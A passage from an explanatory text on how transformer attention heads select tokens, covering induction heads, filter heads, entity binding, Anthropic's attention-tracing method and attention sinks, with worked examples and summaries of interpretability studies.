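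## Induction heads, which find the token that followed last time

Unlike L1H5, which gives the same two words the same score in every text, an induction head scores them according to what came earlier in the text. When the current token has occurred before, the head attends to the token that followed it last time and makes that token a more likely continuation. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley", the head attends from a later "Mrs" to "Dursley". The two words don't resemble each other, and in another story the head would attend from "Mrs" to a different name.

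Elhage and colleagues discovered these heads in small models with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. They gave the model a string of random tokens repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the right places. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the heads had learned from the training text which tokens usually go together, as with "Israel", "K" and "nes". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses this test to define an induction head as any head that, on a repeated random sequence, attends to the token that followed the current one last time and raises that token's probability.

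### How two heads find B

In the sequence A B C A, the model should predict B next. At first, each token's vector encodes only the token's identity and position. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the vectors for B and the last A therefore have no information in common, so one attention layer is not enough and an earlier head has to link them.

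The usual link comes from a previous-token head, in which every token attends to the one just before it. The head adds a copy of that earlier token to the current token's vector, in different coordinates from those that encode the current token. The induction head, in a later layer, computes its query from the coordinates for a vector's own token and its keys from the coordinates for the preceding token.

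The table shows this calculation for an idealised model. In the model, the vectors for different tokens and notes are at right angles to each other, and the induction head gives a score of 8 when a note names the current token and 0 otherwise. As in the models of Elhage and colleagues, a special start token comes before the text.

| Token | Note after the first head | Cosine with the last A | Score for the last A's query | Attention weight |
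|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Start | 0 | 0 | 0.0003 |
| A | Start | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0003 |
| B | A | 0 | 8 | 0.9987 |
| C | B | 0 | 0 | 0.0003 |
| A (current) | C | 1 | 0 | 0.0003 |

The query of the last A encodes A, and only B's key also encodes A, so nearly all the weight goes to B. A head that used only token similarity would give the most weight to the current A, then the first A, and would give B no more weight than C. The QK matrix compares one part of the current token's vector with a different part of the context token's vector, so it is a larger version of the earlier example with a single 3 off the diagonal.

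The head attends to B because of the note, but the value-output matrix then uses only B's own-token part, so the head raises the probability of B. Olsson and colleagues write that information about the attended token itself is "quite irrelevant" to where an induction head attends.

Without the start token, the causal mask would force the first A to attend to itself, so its note would also contain A. The last A would then match B and the first A equally well, so its attention weight would split evenly between them.

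Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement composition, because one head's output becomes part of another head's input. An earlier head can affect a later head's queries, keys or values, and in the basic induction head it affects the keys. To measure composition, they multiplied the matrices of two heads together and compared the size of the product with the sizes of the matrices. Their first diagram showed the induction heads taking input from a single previous-token head. They later found a bug in their software, and the corrected diagram showed two of the induction heads also taking input from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

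GPT-2 can also find B another way, because it adds a code for each token's position to the token's vector at the start. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that in an earlier head, the last A attends to the first A and copies its position. The induction head then shifts this position forward by one and attends to the token there. This method changes the query instead of the key, and the final match is between two positions.

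### Position in one head, content in the other

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, developed a way to check which kind of match a trained head uses. They ran thousands of texts through a model and averaged the token vectors at each position, which cancels out most of what is particular to any one text. The average, minus the overall mean, is the positional part of a vector. What remains after removing the positional part and the mean is the content part. An attention score then splits into four terms:

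score = position · position + position · content + content · position + content · content

Each dot here is a comparison through the head's QK matrix. In the GPT-2 and BLOOM heads that Song and Zhong present, the position–position term accounts for attention to neighbouring tokens, and the content–content term accounts for attention to the token that followed last time. They conclude that induction heads match token information and have not memorised relative positions.

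In this method, "content" covers everything that varies from text to text, including the information B carries about A. A large content–content term therefore doesn't show that B resembles A. The position-shifting route in GPT-2 would appear mainly as a mixed term, because the position that the last A copies varies from text to text, while B's own position does not. Song and Zhong show only a selection of heads, so their examples don't rule that route out elsewhere in the model.

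Muşat and colleagues found the same division of labour in the weights of a transformer with two layers, one head per layer and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. They trained it to read a list of labelled items and then give the label for one of them. In the first layer, the large weights matched each position with the one before it. In the second, the large weights matched the current item with the items that the first head had copied.

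A previous-token head, like any head that mostly attends to a fixed position, doesn't select by relevance. If there is selection by relevance in this case, the previous-token head and the induction head produce it together.

### Evidence that the pair does the copying

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed abruptly, in most cases after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training text. During the same period, the models became much better at using long contexts. The researchers measured this by comparing the prediction error at the 500th token of a text with the error at the 50th. The gap grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model gave the correct token roughly 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. One-layer models developed no induction heads and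 improved little.

This timing is consistent with the mechanism but doesn't prove it, because other combinations of heads could have formed during the same period. For the largest models, there were only about 15 snapshots of the whole training run, so the coincidence is less striking.

Changing the architecture was a better test. Olsson and colleagues let each head mix a token's key with the key of the token before it:

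new key of token j = s × key of token j + (1 − s) × key of token j − 1

Training sets s, a number between 0 and 1. This gives B's key direct access to A, so the model no longer needs a previous-token head. If lacking that access had held one-layer models back, they should now improve, and they did. Models with more layers improved earlier in training than they had without this change.

They also removed individual heads from trained models. In small models without feed-forward layers, almost all the benefit of a long context came from induction heads. In small models with feed-forward layers, the evidence was only suggestive, because heads can also contribute through those layers. They did not remove heads from their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters.

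An informal experiment on GPT-2 small, published as a forum post, tested the note that a previous-token head leaves on each token to record the one before it. The model's previous-token head L4H11 gives the previous token about a hundred times as much attention as all other tokens combined. On a prompt that leads the model to repeat "ninja turtle", GPT-2 gave "turtle" a probability of 99 per cent after the second "ninja". The experimenter then redirected L4H11 so that the note "ninja" would go to an earlier "pirate" instead of to "turtle", and doubled the head's output. GPT-2 then gave "pirate" 65 per cent and "turtle" 26 per cent.

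The prompt had the same words in both runs, so their similarity to "ninja" as words can't explain the change. This is only one prompt, and the doubling makes the effect larger than redirected attention alone would, but the result is what the two-head account predicts.

### What changes in larger models

The 2022 paper also proposed that induction heads cause most of the learning that large models do from their context. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested this on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave each model ten worked examples of a task and a new case to solve. They then compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples demonstrate.

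Induction heads and function-vector heads overlap in behaviour. Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads lowered accuracy, but most of this effect disappeared when they spared the strongest function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Accuracy fell much more when they removed function-vector heads, even when they spared the strongest induction heads.

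This result limits the 2022 proposal but doesn't contradict the mechanism. If the examples pair words with their opposites, the answer to a new case may not appear in the prompt, so a head that copies can't supply it. Yin and Steinhardt also repeated the comparison of early and late tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more harm by that measure than removing function-vector heads, though the difference shrank as models grew.

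Induction heads may still matter for how function-vector heads develop. In the Pythia models, which have public snapshots from training, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt found no function-vector head that later became an induction head.

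Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, looked for composition in seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. He used only the weights, with no text and no information about what any head does, to calculate how strongly each component's output lines up with what later components use as input. In GPT-2 small, this calculation ranked L4H11 as the strongest supplier of keys to all five known induction heads.

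A grouping program then divided the heads of GPT-2 small into communities and put all five induction heads in one community of 30. Wang replaced the outputs of various heads with their averages and measured how much of its ability to predict a repeated random sequence the model lost.

| Heads replaced in GPT-2 small | Share of copying ability lost |
|---|---|
| The five induction heads | 60.8% |
| The whole community of 30 heads | 94.7% |
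| 30 random heads from the same layers (median) | 1.9% |

The five heads that meet the definition therefore do much of the copying, but other heads can do part of it. This is a reason to be cautious about removal experiments in general, since a small drop in performance may mean that other heads compensate.

Wang also deleted just two directions from the token vectors throughout each of six models, which removed 82 to 96 per cent of the copying ability. In GPT-2 small, this raised the prediction error on ordinary text by 1.6 nats, so the correct token got about a fifth of its former probability. In Pythia-6.9B, the error rose by 8.6 nats, so the correct token's probability fell by a factor of more than 5,000. That model could hardly predict ordinary text, so its failure to copy is weak evidence about induction in particular. Deleting two random directions had almost no effect in any of the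 six models.

The claim that induction heads copy tokens literally is well supported in small models, and there is good evidence that larger models contain the same circuit. In models with more than a billion parameters, induction heads seem to contribute little to solving new tasks from examples.

### Similarity or selection

A sceptic can accept all of this and still say that an induction head only compares vectors. The best support for this view comes from the model of Muşat and colleagues. They proved that, in a simplified version of their task, training changes the weights along only 19 directions, and in practice just three of these formed the induction head. The first makes each label attend to its item, the second makes the current item attend to the right label, and the third outputs that label. The second is a multiple of the identity matrix, so the head measures how similar the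 current item is to each copied item by taking an ordinary dot product between the right parts of two vectors.

The comparison with kernel smoothing fits induction heads better than it fits attention in general, because an induction head has something close to observed outputs. Each token in the text serves as an output, and the token before it is the corresponding input. If A has occurred three times, followed twice by B and once by D, an idealised induction head gives B two thirds of the weight and D one third. It estimates from the text what tends to follow A, as Nadaraya and Watson's method would with the same data. Olsson and colleagues describe induction as a kind of nearest-neighbour algorithm, and suggest that larger models apply it to more abstract matches than repeated tokens.

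The other side can answer that similarity doesn't explain why the head compares these parts. The current A resembles the earlier A far more than it resembles B, yet the head attends to B because attending to the earlier A wouldn't reveal what comes next. In the proof of Muşat and colleagues, all weights start at zero, so at first every available token gets equal attention. Training then creates the match because matching reduces prediction errors. GPT-2 can also reach B by matching positions instead of tokens. The two routes use different similarities, but both lead to the token that is useful for the prediction.

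Selection means using tokens because they are relevant, and the sceptic and the defender disagree about which cause "because" refers to. Within a single text, the head gives weight to B because B's record of the preceding token matches the current token. Training produced this matching because it usually leads to a relevant token. The sceptic describes the first cause and the defender describes the second, and both are correct.

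Most further measurements of induction heads can't decide between the two views, because both predict the same attention weights. Training a model on text in which no token follows the same token twice wouldn't help either. Both views predict that no induction heads would form, since Shalizi's version of the similarity claim already includes learned matrices.

The two readings can be distinguished only when the match stays the same but its usefulness changes. Olsson and colleagues give an example from the opening of *Harry Potter*, where "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice and then by "Potter". As induction heads formed, the models became worse at predicting this first "Mrs Potter" because they now predicted "Dursley" again. In this case the models followed the match even though it wasn't relevant. That favours the sceptic's account of what happens within one text, although any selection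 rule will sometimes pick the wrong thing, just as a keyword search sometimes turns up useless passages.

A more decisive experiment would keep the earlier "Mrs Dursley" in the text and add a sentence making clear that the next "Mrs" is someone else. If the head's attention to "Dursley" and its effect on the prediction both stayed the same, the model would be applying a fixed rule about repetition. If either fell, repetition alone could not explain the change, and the model would be relying less on a matching token when it is irrelevant.

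## Heads that test context tokens against a criterion

The criterion for an induction head is always that the token follows an earlier copy of the current one. Other heads take their criterion from the prompt. If a prompt lists a bus, a peach and a pen, followed by a request for the fruit, certain heads in a large language model attend to "peach". If the request is for the vehicle, they attend to "bus".

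Researchers can often tell where a head attends and what information it moves without knowing why it attends there. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues called explaining why the core remaining problem in understanding attention. They gave the example of multiple-choice questions, where the interesting part of the computation is how the model comes to attend to one option instead of another.

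### A score as a sum over pairs of features

Pan and colleagues split attention scores into modes, which come from the QK matrix alone. One can also split the two token vectors into features, directions that each stand for an identifiable property. If the attending token's vector is a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … and the context token's vector is b₁g₁ + b₂g₂ + …, multiplying out gives

score = Σₘ Σₙ aₘ bₙ (fₘ · M gₙ)

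Here M is the QK matrix, including the division by √d. Each term is the product of the strength of a feature in the attending token, the strength of a feature in the context token, and how well the head matches the two features.

Suppose the last token of a prompt has the features "the question is about fruit" (strength 2) and "an answer comes next" (strength 1). "Peach" has the features "fruit" (1.5) and "noun" (1), while "bus" has "vehicle" (1.5) and "noun" (1). The head assigns 2 to the pair "the question is about fruit" and "fruit", 1 to the pair "an answer comes next" and "noun", and 0 to all other pairs.

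| Pair of features | Score for "peach" | Score for "bus" |
|---|---|---|
| Question about fruit, fruit | 2 × 1.5 × 2 = 6 | 0 |
| Answer comes next, noun | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Total | 7 | 1 |

The gap of 6 gives "peach" about 400 times as much weight as "bus". The noun pair raises both scores equally, so it doesn't change this ratio, though it does increase the weight of both words relative to a comma.

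### Anthropic's tracing method

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) applied this decomposition to Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The features came from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn to rebuild each token vector from a few directions in a large dictionary. For a given head and pair of tokens, the method lists the feature pairs that contribute most to the score. It also calculates how much each head contributes to one feature's influence on another.

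Given a prompt that mentions visiting Aunt Sally and ends with a second "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The heads responsible matched features of the second "Aunt" with two kinds of feature on "Sally", one for names in general and one for names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues then removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of "Sally" in 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads. They left the values unchanged, so these heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it. The model then predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally".

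In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the important heads responded to a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of the option "1945". Suppressing this feature on those tokens and adding it to a wrong option changed the model's choice. These heads therefore use a judgment that earlier layers computed. Kamath and colleagues could only partly trace how the model computes it, because the features left too much of the relevant token vectors unexplained.

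Other heads make the comparison themselves. When the model judges whether a banana is yellow, the colour word attends to "banana" through what Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, which give plausible pairs high scores. If the colour word is "red", it attends to "banana" through discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues changed the answer from "Yes" to "No" by weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the queries of these heads. They found no clear sign that the model first recalls the right colour and then compares it with the stated one. The same heads distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23.

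Discordance heads, which attend because two things don't go together, are another exception to the similarity claim. The eigenvalues of their QK matrices tend to be negative, whereas those of concordance heads tend to be positive.

The method explains attention scores, but a token's attention weight also depends on the scores of all competing tokens. Although the method computes those scores too, a researcher has to search them by hand for the features that kept other tokens from getting the most attention. The Aunt Sally analysis also ignored word position, which would matter if the text mentioned two aunts.

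Another difficulty is that many heads often contribute to the same computation. When Kamath and colleagues changed some heads, later heads compensated. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) note in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* that dozens of attention components can carry a single link between features. They retrained models to use far fewer attention connections, which made it easier to identify the heads behind each link between features.

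### The smallest signal responsible for a head's attention

In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) looked for the least one would have to remove to stop a head from attending to a token. They identified a small set of earlier components and a small set of directions. If those components had not written along those directions, the head would not have attended to the token.

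To account for competition, Franco and Crovella replaced softmax with a simpler quantity, relative attention:

relative attention = score of the token − average score of the other available tokens

In the example with only "peach" and "bus", relative attention is 7 − 1 = 6, and the noun pair cancels out. Relative attention is positive whenever a token gets more than an equal share of the weight. It is a sum, so one can divide it among the modes of the QK matrix and then among the earlier heads and layers that wrote along them. The method keeps the fewest modes and components that add up to the total. It doesn't need a second prompt for comparison or a trained dictionary of features.

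The sets of directions were small. Removing the signals changed how well the models did their tasks, even though it barely changed the direction of the token vectors.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, found that the earlier method included many components that made no difference. That method chose directions and components separately, and its substitute for softmax introduced errors. The new version treats each combination of a component and a mode as a separate candidate. It removes the most influential candidates one by one, recalculating the real attention weight each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. On one task in Gemma-2 2B, the average number of links in the traced network fell from 7,086 to 215.

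When GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads label "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, another head writes the same feature into "to", and a later head matches the two and copies "Kelly". If the recipient's name comes first in the pair, the later head still copies it but receives different signals, which reflect more general cues about sentence structure. The same head can therefore apply different criteria in different prompts, depending on the signals it receives from earlier layers.

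A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals. Another automated check found 63 per cent of signals interpretable in GPT-2 small but only 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B. Franco and colleagues call the descriptions suggestive, not conclusive. The method also can't trace what caused a feed-forward layer to write a signal. For "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", it finds that a feed-forward layer adds a feature to "is" that makes a later head match "Dallas" by its geographic associations. That head then brings "Austin" to the end of the prompt, but the method can't explain why the feed-forward layer added that feature.

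### Filter heads

*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest case of a criterion in a query. The researchers gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B lists such as "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen", followed by a request to find the fruit. At the end of the prompt, heads in the middle layers put most of their attention weight on the item that fitted the request. The researchers named them filter heads, after the programming operation that keeps only the list items meeting a condition.

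To test whether the query carries the condition, researchers copied the query from one prompt to another. The first prompt might ask for a fruit, and the second might ask for a vehicle from an entirely different list. With the copied query, a filter head attended to the fruit in the second list instead of the vehicle.

Changing one head often didn't change the model's answer, because other heads compensated. An optimisation procedure, using object types only, therefore chose the 79 heads, fewer than 2 per cent of the total, whose copied queries together had the largest effect. Copying succeeded if the model ranked the item meeting the copied condition above all others in the new list. The table gives the success rates for these 79 heads.

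| Copied condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Type of object, such as fruit | 86.3% |
| Type of object, but nothing in the first list fits | 80% |
| Person's profession | 83.6% |
| Country of a landmark | 57.6% |
| Person's nationality | 50.4% |
| Word that rhymes with another | 4.1% |

The second row is the most informative. If the first prompt asks for a fruit and its answer is "plum", the copied query might simply encode "plum" and match "apple" in the new list because both are fruits. When the first list contains no fruit, there is no such answer to copy, yet the rate hardly falls. The result for professions also matters because the selection procedure never used them.

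Randomly chosen heads had a success rate of zero, and so did the same number of induction heads. Adding the queries for two conditions, such as "fruit" and "vehicle", made the model pick an item that met either condition in 65 per cent of cases. The condition also transferred between languages and between lists in different formats.

A single copied query carried some unwanted information about the answer's position in the first list. Sen Sharma and colleagues reduced this by averaging queries over versions of the first prompt with the answer in different positions, which raised success rates by 7 to 10 percentage points.

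Another experiment tested the role of the keys by copying the "fruit" query and then exchanging the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item in the new list. The model chose the unrelated item in 78 per cent of cases. The head therefore checks the properties in the keys against the condition in the query.

The model also needs these heads to choose items. When Sen Sharma and colleagues restricted the heads' attention at the end of the prompt to the start token, accuracy on questions the model had answered correctly fell to 22.5 per cent. Doing the same to random heads left it at 99.6 per cent. Accuracy fell only to 89.8 per cent for counting the items of a given type, and to 98.6 per cent for checking whether the list contained such an item. Since the tests included only questions the model could answer, it evidently has other ways to do these two tasks and to find rhymes.

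The success rate of copied queries fell almost to zero when the question came before the list. In that order, the model can check each item as it reads it and record the result in the item's own vector. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested this by replacing the item vectors with vectors for the same words from neutral text. Accuracy fell to 46 per cent when the question came first but stayed at 96 per cent when it came last. When they planted the record of a match on an item that met neither prompt's condition, the model chose that item if the question came first.

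### Linking an entity to its attribute

The word "peach" meets a condition such as "is a fruit" in any text. But in "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", only the sentence itself links "pie" to Ann, so a model must use that link to answer "What does Ann love?" Earlier studies of short lists had concluded that models find the answer by position. On this account, the model picks "pie" because Ann and "pie" are both in the second clause.

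Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (*Mixing Mechanisms*, 2025) found that models combine this method with two others. They distinguished the three by copying the last token's whole vector from one prompt to another, just before the model retrieves the answer. In their example, the receiving prompt lists what four people love (Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea) and ends with a question about Tim. The vector comes from a prompt that lists Ann second, as loving pie, and ends with a question about what Ann loves.

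| What the copied vector might encode | Answer in the new prompt |
|---|---|
| Position: the second clause | Jam |
| The entity in the question: Ann | Ale |
| A pointer to the answer: pie | Pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | Tea |

The model needs the pointer because of the causal mask. In "Tim loves tea", the vector for "Tim" can't include information about "tea", which comes later. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model therefore can't find "Tim" by looking for a name marked with "tea". An earlier step has to produce a pointer to "Tim".

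To test whether the copied vector already contained the answer, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used an answer, such as "cod", that didn't appear in the new prompt. The model didn't answer "cod" when they copied the vector before retrieval, but it did when they copied it one layer later, after retrieval. So before retrieval, the vector held something that works only if the matching token is in the context.

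In lists of 20 groups, position controlled the answer near the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from nearby groups, which suggests that the model tracked position only approximately. The other two methods gave sharper signals. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues modelled position as a bell curve and the other two signals as single peaks, the predicted answer probabilities had a similarity of about 0.95 to Gemma-2 2B's, where 1 means identical. A model based on exact position alone scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 scored by spreading the probability evenly over all groups.

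Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same mixture in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. When they added up to 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, the entity signal weakened and the position signal became more blurred for early groups. They suggest this may be why models often miss information in the middle of long texts. Some of the difficulty may therefore arise before a head compares anything, because its query doesn't specify the right item precisely enough.

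### Finding the directions that carry the match

The binding experiments copied whole token vectors, so they did not identify the heads involved. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (February 2026) examined individual heads of both kinds, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. For a chosen property, the method multiplies queries by keys and compares the average for matching pairs with the average for non-matching ones:

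difference = average of q kᵀ over matching pairs − average of q kᵀ over non-matching pairs

Each product q kᵀ is a matrix with an entry for each pair of a query entry and a key entry. Subtracting the averages cancels whatever doesn't depend on the match. Singular value decomposition then finds the directions in the queries and keys that carry the property.

In filter heads, each category, such as fruit or animals, took up a single direction. Swapping two items' key components along five such directions moved much of the attention from one item to the other, far more than swapping along five random directions did. Some attention did not move, so the heads also respond to something the method missed.

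For binding, the analysis found nine heads that attended to the correct box in prompts such as "the jam is in box Z". The order of the items usually took up two or three directions, and the identity of the item in the question took up nine or ten. Swapping either set of directions moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. In one example, the order directions also contributed to a head's score for one wrong box, and the identity directions contributed to its score for another.

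The method finds only properties that a researcher already has in mind, but it makes the similarity claim more precise. In the few directions that matter, the query for a category aligns with the keys of its members, so the head does match by similarity there. However, the query represents a condition from the question, not a word that resembles "peach".

### How much evidence a claim about a head needs

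Researchers can easily attribute to a head a role it doesn't have. They often rely on three tests: whether removing the head harms performance on a task, whether information about the task can be decoded from the head's activity, and whether restoring that activity reverses the harm. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) added a fourth test, whether the head's activity transfers the supposed operation to another prompt.

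Quirke studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and times. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing five heads harmed clock-time problems much more than other tasks. Restoring the leading head's activity while the model read the prompt undid 82 per cent of the harm. Moving this head's activity from one problem to another carried over general information about the first prompt, not its operation. When Quirke moved the activity from an addition problem to a subtraction problem, the log-probability of the addition problem's answer rose by 1.209. The corresponding figure rose more, by 1.338, when both problems used the same operation.

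None of the heads that Quirke tested in this way transferred an operation cleanly. The full test covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and he does not rule out such heads. His method could detect a known task signal when the new prompt left the task open, but the same signal had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite. So a failed transfer may reflect the method's limits.

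Filter heads pass the kind of test that Quirke's heads failed, even against an explicit competing request. Differences in method may explain this. Quirke chose heads by how much harm removing them caused, while Sen Sharma and colleagues chose theirs by how well the heads' queries transferred. Sen Sharma and colleagues also changed dozens of heads at once and moved only the queries, leaving behind whatever the heads had gathered from the first prompt. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam and colleagues, 2025) found that a head's role depends on its interactions with other heads, which is another reason to test heads in groups.

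Quirke's result is a greater problem for claims based on removal or readable information alone. For instance, the detailed descriptions of signals in the Dallas and basketball prompts need support from interventions before we can treat them as descriptions of what those heads do in general.

### Decision or lookup

Even if filter heads apply a condition, one can still describe the operation as a lookup in which earlier layers determine what would be relevant and the head only finds the matching entry. The multiple-choice heads fit this description well, because the "correct answer" feature is already on the right option when they attend to it. The model's behaviour when a question comes before a list also fits, since the model can mark the matching item as it processes the list.

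When the question comes last, the causal mask rules out such a mark, so "peach" has the same vector whether the question is about a fruit or a vehicle. The model therefore has to compare the items with the condition after the question appears. The copied queries indicate that filter heads do much of this comparison themselves, since a query copied from a list without any fruit can still make a head attend to the fruit in another list.

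The heads don't determine what the prompt requires, though. Given a copied "fruit" query, they attend to the fruit even when the prompt asks for a vehicle. Earlier layers turn the question into a condition, and the heads apply it. This is selection by relevance if one credits it to the whole network rather than to the head alone.

Experiments on filter heads also include a version of the test that was missing for induction heads. When the question changes but the list stays the same, a different item becomes useful, and the heads' attention changes accordingly. Replacing the query alone redirects the heads, which is experimental evidence against Shalizi's objection that attention ignores the current state of the system.

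However, these experiments use unusually simple kinds of relevance, where the question names the property that the right item must have or the entity it belongs to. In a long report, the sentence that answers a question may share no category with the question and be useful only in combination with another sentence. A head can match such a sentence only if earlier layers have worked out a condition that the sentence meets.

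## The first token, which draws much attention and contributes little

Filter heads distribute their attention according to the question, but large language models put most of their attention on a token unrelated to any question. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that Llama 3.1 405B places almost 80 per cent of its attention on the first token of a typical prompt. In most models this token is a marker that opens every text. The causal mask stops it from drawing on later tokens, so its vector is the same in every prompt and carries no information about the prompt's content. Researchers call a token that attracts attention in this way an attention sink.

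Sinks are more common in larger models. In Llama 3.1 8B, 46 per cent of heads place on average more than 0.8 of their attention on the first token. The figure is 73 per cent in the 70B model and 78 per cent in the 405B model.

### The failure that made sinks known

Xiao, Tian and colleagues made this effect widely known in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), while trying to save memory. A model that generates text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so an obvious way to save memory is to keep only the most recent ones. They tried this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens.

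| Tokens kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The latest 1,024 | 5,158 |
| The first 4 and the latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and the latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

Line breaks worked nearly as well as the book's own opening, so the position of these tokens mattered much more than their content. Xiao and colleagues ran several models stably on texts of 4 million tokens by always keeping the first four tokens, although the models could still use only the text in the window.

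Losing a few tokens that contribute little does so much damage because softmax makes the remaining weights sum to one. If a head gives the first token 0.9 of its weight, removing that token multiplies every other weight by ten. A head that was adding almost nothing then adds a full-strength average of the remaining tokens' values.

### How a head switches itself off

A head's attention weights must sum to one at every position, even where nothing in the context matches its query. If the head spread the weight evenly, it would add an average of unrelated values to the token's vector. Training avoids this by giving the first token a high score and a very short value vector. A weight of 0.9 on a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.2.

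Measured values fit this description. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that the first token's value typically has between 0.05 and 0.30 of the length of an ordinary value in the same head. If one treats it as zero, as *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) does, the head's output becomes

output ≈ (1 − weight of the first token) × average of the other values

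The average uses the other tokens' weights, rescaled to add up to one. The first factor, the share of weight not on the first token, scales the head's output. Suppose the first token scores 9 and 1,000 other tokens score 0. The first token then takes 89 per cent of the weight, and the head outputs little. If one more token scores 12, that token takes 95 per cent and the first token drops to 5 per cent. Softmax by itself only compares tokens with one another, so the best of many poor matches can still get a large share of the weight unless a sink, such as the first token, sets a threshold that a match has to beat.

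One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the first token. Barbero and colleagues compare this to an if-else statement. Among the value vectors they plotted for this head, the apostrophe's was the longest and the first token's was the shortest.

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that softmax models need an attention sink to solve some tasks. In his task, the model must output the average of the preceding tokens when it reaches a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. A one-layer model could produce the zeros by shrinking the values of ordinary tokens, but it would then have nothing to average at the trigger. To get the error close to zero, it must put nearly all its weight on the first token at every position except the trigger. Deeper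 models need such a sink in at least one layer, at some position. The sink isn't necessary if the weights don't have to add up to one. Ran-Milo constructed a solution without a sink using ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't normalise the rest.

### Measuring what a token contributes

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, proposed a measure that takes the values into account:

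contribution = attention weight × (length of value / length of output) × cosine between value and output

Here, a token's value is its value vector multiplied by the head's output matrix. The contributions add up to one, like attention weights, but a token whose value points against the output has a negative contribution. The table applies the formula to the earlier numbers, first with the two values at right angles and then with them in opposite directions.

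| | First token | Other token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Length of value | 0.1 | 2 |
| Contribution, right angles | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Contribution, opposite directions | −0.82 | 1.82 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token receives 0.708 of the attention on average but makes 0.142 of the contribution. Contribution is measured by comparing each value vector with the combined output of all the heads in a layer. The first token's attention weight explains 8 per cent of the variation in its contribution, compared with 45 per cent for later tokens.

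Cunningham and Muça Cirone checked whether the measure identifies important tokens by ranking the tokens in each layer, setting the values of the highest or lowest to zero, and recording the change in perplexity. They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on school mathematics problems and educational web pages. Contribution weights gave the best ranking, since removing their top tokens did the most harm and removing their bottom tokens did the least. Raw attention weights gave the worst ranking. Multiplying them by the length of the value improved the ranking, and including the value's direction improved it further.

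The main tests did not remove sinks. When the researchers allowed sinks to be removed and ranked tokens by attention weight, they removed the sinks early and the models collapsed. Cunningham and Muça Cirone count this against attention weights, because the weights rank a structural token as if it were important. But the test judges importance by the harm that removal causes, and by that standard the high ranking was correct. The heads need the first token to work, even though it is irrelevant to what the text says.

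Sinks also make attention appear more focused. Measured by entropy, a common measure of concentration, the average head in Llama 3.1 8B is about as focused as one that spreads its weight evenly over 3 tokens. Without the first token, the figure is about 14, or about 10 using contributions instead of weights.

The highest attention scores, which go to the first token, therefore don't measure relevance, contrary to Millière and Buckner's description. Token similarity doesn't explain these scores either, because tokens of every kind give the first token a high score.

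### Storage, suppression or protection

Xiao and colleagues regarded attention sinks as tokens that receive surplus attention weight. The first token is the easiest to train for this role because every later token can attend to it.

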